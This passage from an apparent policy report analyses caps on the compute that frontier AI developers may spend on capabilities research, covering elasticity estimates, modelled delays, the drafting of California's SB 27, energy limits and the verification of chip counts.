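The table's last row uses an estimate by Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected figures on wages, headcount, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They measured how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages, and estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes compute and labour good substitutes.

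The other estimate from the same data was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for strict complements.

The two estimates differ in how they count compute. The first counts it in FLOPs. The price of a FLOP fell steeply relative to wages over the decade, while the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. Buyers who spend a larger share on something as it gets cheaper are substituting it for other things, so the first estimate is above one. The second counts compute in experiments close in scale to the largest models. These experiments grew along with the models, so the price of each one rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when the price rises on something they cannot replace.

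Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two estimates. They have better data for the first, but point out that if it were correctly specified, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the answer. The second has a serious data problem because the companies do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Differences in the ratio between companies would do no harm if each company's ratio stayed fixed over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

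The elasticity also affects how likely an intelligence explosion is, meaning a period in which AI systems improve AI software, the better software does still better research, and progress accelerates without new chips. Whitfill and Wu show that compute caps the research effort if the elasticity is below one. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as the field advances that a fixed team of humans could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If the elasticity is above one, an explosion is at least possible.

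A limit on research compute slows progress most when compute is hard to replace, but an intelligence explosion is also less likely in that case, which complicates the case for ceilings. An explosion could still start, and a ceiling could still slow it, if compute becomes a bottleneck only late in the process. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calls this bottleneck the best objection to such an explosion, but predicts that it would stop one only in the late stages, when AI might already be far more capable than people. More recent theory has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows that experiment compute may be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

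### How much compute past discoveries took

Another approach is to measure the compute used to discover current methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining advances used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used for each original paper. The experiments for the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. The cluster of 100,000 H100s in the earlier worked example would perform that much computation in one second.

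Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no computing in total, often because they only rearranged the same arithmetic to run faster. Some of these still needed many chips at once for testing. ZeRO, for example, a way of spreading a model's training over many chips, used a negligible number of operations but required hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

About half of the advances would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. A limit of eight H100s per developer would also have allowed about half. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and favours trading some speed for safety, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

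The count understates a cap's effect in some ways and overstates it in others. It leaves out failed experiments and many of the later tests that showed a method still worked in large models, which may have used far more compute than the published successes. Some valuable ideas also look mediocre in small experiments, as the previous section noted. But researchers under a cap would have used compute more carefully, so some of the "impossible" half might have appeared anyway.

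The compute behind new advances has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips have become cheaper. If that continued to 2028, the median advance would take about 10^24 FLOP and hardware equivalent to 1,000 H100s. But researchers may have used more chips partly because more were available.

### Modelled delays

To estimate how long a ceiling would delay AI development, forecasters have to assume something about how algorithmic progress depends on compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. In this model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length, so a doubling that took six months would take twelve. This holds only if algorithmic progress slows along with compute. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, models with more training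 compute do complete longer tasks, roughly as the model predicts. This supports the part of the model about training, but it doesn't show what researchers would achieve with fewer experiments.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Simple arithmetic, separate from their model, shows how much the slowdown depends on how easily other inputs can substitute for compute. If a company would otherwise spend 64% of its compute on capabilities research, as in their invented example, the cap cuts that compute by 77%. Progress that would have taken one year then takes about 2.1 years under the square-root rule and 4.3 years under strict complements. Growth in the company's total compute would shorten both times.

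A delay of a year seems plausible on these figures, but someone who accepts Barnett's results could reasonably expect a shorter one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 15% of that is 255,000. Nearly all the published discoveries that Barnett counted needed only a small fraction of such a budget. The cap would therefore have to slow OpenAI by limiting the large experiments and training runs that his count mostly omits.

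In August 2026 the AI Futures Project modelled its own, stricter scheme, under which companies must devote at least 70% of compute to external inference and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The scheme starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, for which the project's members give median dates from 2027 to 2030. The project assumes that the safety research also advances capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the scheme works like a 10% cap. To limit that spillover, it would require companies to publish their safety research, including most of the code, so that a company hiding capabilities research there would share it with rivals.

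The project's members admit that a constant percentage gains most of its time early, when it is less needed. If a ceiling halves the rate of progress throughout, a stage that would have taken a year gains another year, while a later stage that would have taken two weeks gains only two weeks. They most want time in the later stage, because the risks are higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. They also modelled a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to assist AI research. Compared with the allocation minimums, this rule gives faster progress at low capability levels and slower progress at high ones. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* similarly argues that pauses do not maximise the time available at critical capability levels, and recommends layered limits on research compute and a tax on deploying highly capable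 models.

A delay in one country may also be less useful than its length suggests. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, so it expects a slowdown in the US alone to gain at most a year or so. Larsen and Dean say the year of delay they estimate would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that time to arrange something more durable.

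### Why a limit on training runs wears away

All these schemes restrict experiments. If a cap covered only large training runs, researchers could keep finding better methods, and the same amount of compute would produce a more capable model every year. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts the rate at about 3.5-fold.

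Suppose the best existing model took 10^26 FLOP to train, and a regulator then limits new runs to 10^25. If efficiency triples every year, a run within the limit can match the old model after just over two years. From then on, capabilities rise again, even though nobody has broken or changed the rule. To hold capabilities steady, the regulator would have to cut the limit by two-thirds every year, from 10^25 to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP within three years.

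If the regulator instead lifts the limit after those two years, the company can immediately spend 10^26 FLOP using methods about ten times as efficient. It then makes much of two years' progress in one run, which gives everyone else less time to adjust. The jump would probably be smaller than tenfold, because some methods that worked in small experiments would fail at full scale. Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run raises the same issue on a much smaller scale.

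Chips can accumulate too. The AI Futures Project warns that a long international agreement could leave a large stock of compute, which it calls "dry tinder", outside capabilities research, and that this stock could make progress very fast if the agreement collapsed.

Companies can also move effort to training that the limit does not cover. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic objects to a limit on pretraining because it would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning and leave them time to find better training methods. Two OpenAI models show how much reinforcement learning can add. GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149.

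How quickly a FLOP limit erodes is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs and training recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. That is well below the threefold estimate, but their runs went only up to 10^19 FLOP and could not measure gains that appear at larger scales or that companies keep secret.

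The large share from data matters for anyone drafting a limit, because generating and filtering data uses compute before the training run, and a cap on the run alone would not cover it. Larsen and Dean's definition of capabilities research includes this work.

### Whether AI research is already speeding up

If AI systems are already speeding up research, a ceiling set from past rates of progress would lose its effect sooner than expected. METR, a research group that evaluates advanced AI, examined this in November 2026 using data that OpenAI had published on 13 of its models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the models' loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year.

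Loss can fall because a company uses more compute or because it uses compute more efficiently, and only efficiency gains weaken a FLOP limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) offers a possible explanation for the steep part of the curve that does not involve automated researchers. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ordinary human research, and then scaled up quickly on chips it already had. If gw is right, the curve steepened because a limit on large training runs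 had ended, and it would not stay that steep.

METR's own follow-up also gives reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of AI capability show no such break in trend. METR hypothesizes that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, an ability that pretraining loss does not measure.

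METR had found a smaller acceleration at Anthropic a few weeks earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing research and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check these findings.

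The blogger nostalgebraist disputes the cause of Anthropic's speedup in late 2025. In a comment on METR's findings in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's rate of progress also roughly doubled, once, when it introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. Anthropic could have made the same gain later.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no comparable change. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research and development. Some components of the work were becoming automated, but humans remained involved. Yet by late November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was describing AI's help in building its successors as a major factor behind AI's growing capabilities, according to The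 News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The safety report is probably the better evidence because it assessed the question directly, though it is also a company's account of its own work.

Google's finding and METR's can both be true, since they concern different companies. AI can also speed up coding a great deal without speeding up the whole process if researchers still have to wait for experiments. Such delays would fit a low elasticity, while METR's failure to find a bottleneck at Anthropic would fit a higher one.

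But all this evidence comes from a time when compute was growing rapidly. Nobody has published a record of how a leading company did research after losing 70% of its experiment compute. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pilot its proposals, starting with a minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety research. Such a pilot could provide a first, modest measurement of the effect of losing compute, if the company took the compute from capabilities research and recorded how those researchers worked without it.

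## Writing a ceiling that can be counted

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would cap the percentage of compute that the largest AI developers may use for frontier AI research and development. The bill leaves the percentage blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, yet they list several ways a company could report less research without doing less. Many of these gaps come from the bill's definitions, and anyone who drafts a ceiling has to settle the same questions of definition.

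### The quantity

FLOP is the obvious unit for limiting a single training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, points out that a developer can estimate the figure before training and others can verify it afterwards.

FLOP works less well as a measure of everything a company does. Logs usually record which chips a job had and for how long, so someone has to estimate the operations, and the result depends on the method. Suppose a company gives half of its H100s to research, in 16-bit arithmetic, and half to customers, in 8-bit arithmetic, which runs about twice as fast. Research then takes half of the company's chip-hours but a third of its operations, counted at peak speed. SB 27 uses operations and lets each developer decide how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues warn that a developer can pick the method that makes its research share look smallest.

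Chip-hours are easier to log and leave less room for this, although someone still has to assign a weight to each type of chip.

A rule about what companies do with their chips is best written as a share of compute. It applies to companies of any size, and some errors cancel out. For example, if a company overstates the speed of all its chips by 20%, the share stays the same. But calculating the share requires a complete account of the company's compute, and somebody has to classify every large job.

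Megawatts need no classification at all, which is both their attraction and their main drawback.

### The period

A cap of 19% over a calendar year would let a company put its whole fleet on capabilities research for 69 days in a row if it did none for the rest of the year. That is long enough for a very large training run. The company could also use one year's allowance in its last 69 days and the next year's in its first 69, for a continuous burst of more than four months. Applying the cap over a rolling period, meaning any twelve consecutive months, prevents the double burst but still allows a 69-day one.

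If the same cap is measured over two weeks, a company can train on its whole fleet for less than three days. It could instead train steadily on 19% of its chips, but a run that would have taken 30 days on the whole fleet would then take 158. Managers would lose much of their freedom to move chips around, and an ordinary rush before a deadline would put a lab in violation. A rolling quarter, which allows about 17 days on the whole fleet, seems a reasonable compromise.

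The reporting period can be shorter than the period the cap covers. Larsen and Dean suggest a public report every two weeks, and SB 27 would require one every month, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Frequent reports stop a company from reporting only a week that makes it look good. Anthropic has published an estimate that safety work used about 6% of its research and development compute, but the estimate covers only 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

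### Companies and rented chips

SB 27's cap would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months, including staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that exceeding either a cost threshold or a compute threshold should be enough to trigger a rule, because developers can trade one for the other. For example, a developer can replace expensive text from human writers with text from a model, which costs little but takes a lot of compute. SB 27's cap would apply only to developers that exceed both thresholds, so a developer could escape it by staying below either one.

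Lifland and colleagues worry most about the exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. Only research on larger models counts towards the billion dollars, so companies might avoid the cap by using smaller ones for their research. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. The spending test already spares universities and small firms, which is the usual reason for such a threshold.

The ceiling also has to specify which company each chip's use counts toward. Anthropic rents chips from Google and others, so a cap on the chips a company owns would count Anthropic's research toward Google's limit and leave Anthropic almost unlimited. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating the compute each developer uses, whoever owns the chips. A ceiling can do the same by counting each chip-hour toward the limit of the company that uses it.

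Outsourcing is harder to deal with. A start-up could do AI research with a large developer's models, and that developer could end up with the results without the work counting towards its cap. Casper and colleagues would count purchased services towards the cap and treat firms in a formal partnership as one developer. The AI Futures Project would also have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data. Neither proposal covers a start-up that makes a discovery on its own and is then bought.

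### Converting between chip types

A company with several types of chip needs a weight for each type to calculate its total. Epoch AI weights chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. Both give a TPP of about 15,800, so a company can't meaningfully change its total by choosing one of these formats over the other.

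TPP doesn't measure memory speed, however. When a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Nvidia's H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but reads its memory about 1.4 times as fast. Suppose a company has equal numbers of both and uses the H100s for research and the H200s for customers. Research takes 50% of its compute by TPP and 41% by memory speed, so the company would break a 45% cap on research only if the rule weighted chips by TPP.

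Companies with a wider mix of chips have more room to exploit this, which Lifland and colleagues consider unfair as well as risky. Larsen and Dean propose that each company publish its conversion ratios. A single table of ratios from the regulator would be safer. It would misjudge some chips, but companies could exploit those errors only by moving research to chips that the table undervalues.

### Idle chips

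In Larsen and Dean's illustrative allocation, 7% of compute is idle. This includes downtime, spare machines kept ready for failures, and new racks not yet in use.

If idle chips count in the total and about 7% of chips are idle, a 19% cap on research allows it to use 20.4% of the running compute, which is a small difference. But a company that has just taken delivery of a large data centre might have half its chips idle, and the same cap would then allow research to use 38% of its running compute. Leaving idle chips out of the total closes this loophole. It also gives the company a reason to prove how many chips were running, since each chip serving customers raises the amount of research it may do.

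Unlike a count of operations, a count of chip-hours includes chips that a job has reserved but is not using, for example while a failed run restarts. Including them seems right, because nobody else can use them in the meantime.

### What belongs in a model's total

Regulators who limit training runs must also decide which runs to count, because a modern model is the product of many. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act counts much more, including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, which is further training for particular tasks. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a covered model as a new one if a developer fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

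Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for this kind of accounting:

1. Count all the cost and compute that the developer spent on the way to the final system.
2. Leave out free, openly available resources that already existed.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
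6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

They defend the first principle mainly by pointing to distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DeepSeek-V3 learned partly from R1, another DeepSeek model, but its famously low training cost doesn't include the cost of R1. Guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would allow developers to leave this out.

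The second principle creates a loophole of its own. A developer could publish a half-trained model, download it again and continue training it with the count reset to zero. The three authors therefore suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months.

They admit that grey areas will remain, such as basic research that later helps several models. A cap on a company's total research compute avoids that problem because no one has to decide which model an experiment belongs to.

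### One training run, estimated twice

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 for providers of general-purpose AI models describe two ways to estimate training compute. A developer may use either, or another method, if it judges the result accurate to within 30%. The first way starts from the hardware:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The second starts from the model's architecture. For a standard language model that uses all its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on every piece of text, the formula is

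FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to correct the error.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to try both.

- **From the hardware:** Meta reported 30.84 million H100 chip-hours and utilisation of 38% to 43%. At 40%, 30.84 million × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP.
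- **From the architecture:** The model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The hardware estimate is 16% higher, probably because the chip-hours include interruptions and other work that the formula omits. This difference is within the Commission's margin, but the two estimates are not fully independent because developers commonly calculate utilisation from the architecture formula. A regulator who had only the chip-hours and guessed utilisation at 30% to 50% would get an estimate between 3.3 and 5.5 × 10^25.

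The architecture method requires knowing the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so someone who put the larger number into the formula would overestimate its training compute 18-fold. The formula also misses much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem before it learns from any of them. As reinforcement learning grows, chip-hours become the more reliable starting point for an estimate.

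### Capabilities research and safety research

The hardest term to define in a cap on capabilities research is "capabilities research" itself. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and concede that they cannot define the category precisely. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, observe that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. They make exceptions for safety work, so that companies can put their remaining compute into it, and for outside access to models, because it spreads power and information about what the models can do.

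Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. They also think it doesn't matter how a rule classifies activities that need little compute. This makes classifying the work much more manageable, since a few hundred large jobs can account for most of a company's compute. Barnett's count of past discoveries showed that some important ideas need almost no compute, but a compute cap would not stop those anyway.

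Casper and colleagues propose nearly the same rule. Their exemption covers only work that reduces risk without improving the model, such as removing child abuse images from training data or testing for national security risks, and the developer must justify each exemption in writing.

The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator can draw this line, because companies know far more about their own research than the regulator does and most research will probably mix both aims. It hopes to avoid the problem by making companies publish their safety research, apart from some of the code. A company could then use its safety compute for anything, but its competitors would also benefit from any capabilities research it did with that compute. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety minimum of 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25%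 if the rule worked.

Three invented projects show where each approach runs into trouble.

**Training a model to follow instructions more reliably** can make it safer and also makes it a better product. Under Larsen and Dean's definition, this is capabilities research, whatever the team intended. That classification is clear, but it makes useful safety work compete with product research for the same capped compute. Under the publication rule, the company can do the work on its safety compute and loses only its lead over rivals. The field may move faster, though, because every developer can use the published method, including developers in countries without a ceiling.

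An auditor inside the company could privately read research that examines the newest model's inner workings for signs of deception, and could classify it fairly easily. Publishing the research might reveal the model's design, so the company would be tempted to study an older or simpler model instead. The AI Futures Project recognises this problem and would let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. But the auditors would still have to make sure that the company published any progress on capabilities, so they would still have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to make unnecessary.

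Programming tasks built to test whether a model can automate AI research can also train a model to do that research, so an auditor cannot classify the project from its code alone. Larsen and Dean's records would help, because they link each research job to the data it used and the jobs it started. If the company published the tasks, other developers could train on them, and the test would soon be of little use.

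Classification by auditors therefore seems better for a cap, where any doubtful project can count as capabilities research. Publication is more useful for a safety minimum, where companies have the opposite incentive and will want to call everything safety research. The two can also be combined. The AI Futures Project considers auditor checks a competitive alternative for its safety minimum. The auditors would estimate how much a company would gain from any capabilities insights.

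Larsen and Dean propose that each company's report describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. With 30 independent draws, a project that used 10% of the non-capabilities compute would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and one that used 1% would have a 26% chance.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which a leaky boundary between safety and capabilities research matters a good deal. Committing a fixed share of compute to safety before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside in this model, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The model also casts some doubt on whether a cap is needed. If full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers the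 chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions about how much safety research achieves and how much service customers may lose. A safety minimum needs the same boundary as a cap, so the drafter would still have to define it.

### How a percentage cap loosens

Larsen and Dean's illustrative allocation shows how a percentage cap works over time. In the last column, the company's total compute has grown from 100 units to 337.

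| Use | Share before the cap | Share under the cap | Units after growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 64 |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 172 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% | 11% | 37 |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% | 37 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 24 |

If customer work that later serves as training data also counts as capabilities research, the cut is from 66% to 20%. The 66% starting point is roughly realistic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

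If the total grows 2.5-fold a year, capabilities research regains its old level after ln(64 ÷ 19) ÷ ln(2.5) = 1.33 years, or about 16 months. Growth could well be faster. Josh You puts OpenAI's spending growth at threefold a year in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute because prices change, but Epoch AI also finds that both companies have been adding compute faster than the world overall.

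| Yearly growth in total compute | Time to regain the old level under a 19% cap | Under a 5% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 16 months | 33 months |
| 3-fold | 13 months | 28 months |
| 4-fold | 11 months | 22 months |

The cap still works after that point. Without it, capabilities research would also have grown, to about 216 units after 16 months. With steady 2.5-fold growth, the capped company always has 30% of the research compute it would otherwise have had, which puts it 16 months behind its uncapped path. How much this delays AI also depends on how well researchers can make do with less compute.

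A fixed absolute cap of 19 units is much stricter. After three years of 2.5-fold growth, the company would have about 1,560 units in total and, without the cap, would have used 1,000 of them for capabilities research. The cap would hold it to less than 2% of those 1,000 units. Only better methods and reporting errors could loosen the limit. But errors in the chip weights would no longer cancel out, so a regulator would have to get the weight of every new chip right. A company could also split in two to get a second allowance, unless the rule treated the parts as one developer.

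A falling percentage is a workable compromise. To hold capabilities research at 19 units while the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the cap would have to fall to 7.6% after one year and about 3% after two. Mowshowitz (2026), who endorses SB 27 in *RTFB*, explains that the bill would let the state change its limits over time. He also reports that roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes other parts of the bill but worries about fractional compute caps. SB 27 also includes a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) favour combining a cap with a waiting period because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

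### When to limit electricity instead

An energy ceiling is better than a compute ceiling when the aim is to limit all computing at a site and the verifier cannot see what the chips are doing. Two rival countries might agree to meters on each other's largest data centres long before they let foreign auditors read their companies' research logs. An energy ceiling is also simpler to draft because it doesn't require a boundary between safety and capabilities research, a table of chip weights, or a special rule for idle chips, which draw less power.

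Electricity is a poor basis for a rule about how a company divides its compute, because a bill doesn't show how much power went to serving customers and how much to research. It also works badly in a shared data centre, where the site's meter covers several companies. A ceiling in chip-hours is more practical for a developer that rents space in many such buildings.

An energy ceiling also allows more computing as chips become more efficient. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a total of over 10 gigawatts for the chips in its headline, or roughly 670 watts per H100-equivalent. The older H100 site in the first worked example needed 1,530 watts per chip. A limit of 100 MW would allow about 65,000 H100-equivalents at that site's efficiency and 150,000 at the world average. This comparison is rough, since the two wattage figures may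 not include the same cooling and other overhead.

In the earlier comparison, which assumed the same overhead for both, B200 servers provided 1.6 times as much computing as H100 servers from the same connection. To cancel out that upgrade, a regulator would have to lower the limit by about 37%. Better training methods loosen the limit further. If they triple training efficiency every year, two years of progress and one such upgrade would let a site do with one megawatt-hour what used to take about 14.

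A regulator could reset the limit every year based on the chips each site has installed. That would keep the amount of computing roughly constant, but operators would gain nothing from buying more efficient chips, and some would keep running old chips that waste electricity.

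## Checking how many chips a company controls

Any cap on a company's computing depends on a complete count of its chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips and uses 19,000 of them for capabilities research, the most that a 19% cap allows. It also has 30,000 chips that the verifier doesn't know about, all used for the same research. Its true research share is 49,000 chips out of 130,000, or 38%. An auditor could check every record from the declared chips and find nothing wrong.

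In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) separate checking declared work from searching for undeclared work, which could take place in a known data centre or a hidden one. Logs and power meters help only at sites the verifier knows about.

### Declarations and delivery papers

The verifier starts with the operator's own declaration, which should list each chip's type, serial number, location, owner and user, and first checks it against purchase orders, leases and shipping papers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how this could work for American export controls. An auditor would pick chips at random and follow each one's papers from the manufacturer to the data centre that received it. The paper rates the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure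 corporate structures.

Chips can also pass through several sellers before reaching the company that uses them. Nvidia sells some directly and others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. American officials hold export licences and shipping records, but these show the total ever sent to a buyer, not what is at a site today.

### Counting chips where they are made

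Chipmakers' sales data provide a check that doesn't depend on the buyer's word. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) explain in *How to Catch a GPU* that this is feasible because so few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A verifier with access to a handful of companies could count most new AI chips as they are made and track each one to a data centre. China also produces AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend line, so a worldwide count would need access to Chinese factories too.

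Outsiders have no such access, but they can estimate much from public figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-ownership data uses chipmakers' revenue and typical prices to estimate the number of chips sold, then divides the chips among buyers. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share, such as 21% for Microsoft. Epoch AI adjusts these estimates where a company's total capital spending suggests a different figure.

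Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI used this method to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. These figures are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips, because Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to "other" owners.

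Epoch AI has allocated most of these chips by estimated market share, without seeing invoices, so "traced" overstates what it did. In April 2026 it found that it had counted about a million H100-equivalents of Oracle's chips a second time under "other", according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. That was about 5% of the estimated world total.

The other 4.5 million are not necessarily hidden either. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that "other" includes well-known firms such as CoreWeave, a cloud company with 850 MW of active data centres, as well as national laboratories and businesses that buy their own chips. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

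### When chips move on

Sales records show who bought chips, but the buyer may pass them on. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a central estimate of 660,000, in violation of American export controls. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which Epoch AI assumes could account for between 10% and 80% of all smuggled chips.

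A verifier can sometimes spot diverted chips by comparing counts from two sources. According to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 does not prove smuggling, since some chips might have been in storage or transit, but an inspector could start by looking for those chips. Customs records can be compared between countries in the same way. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

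### Rented chips

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, so even a perfect list of chip owners would be little help in counting the chips they control. Epoch AI's ownership figures count rented chips under the cloud company. The missing information is in the cloud company's billing records, which show what chips each customer had and for how long.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers estimate each customer's computing from these records, using the hardware formula in the European Commission's guidelines (chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation). For example, 60,000 H100s rented for 90 days at 34% utilisation perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. The paper gives 60,000 as roughly the number of H100s a customer would need for a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but by the formula about 38,000 would be enough.

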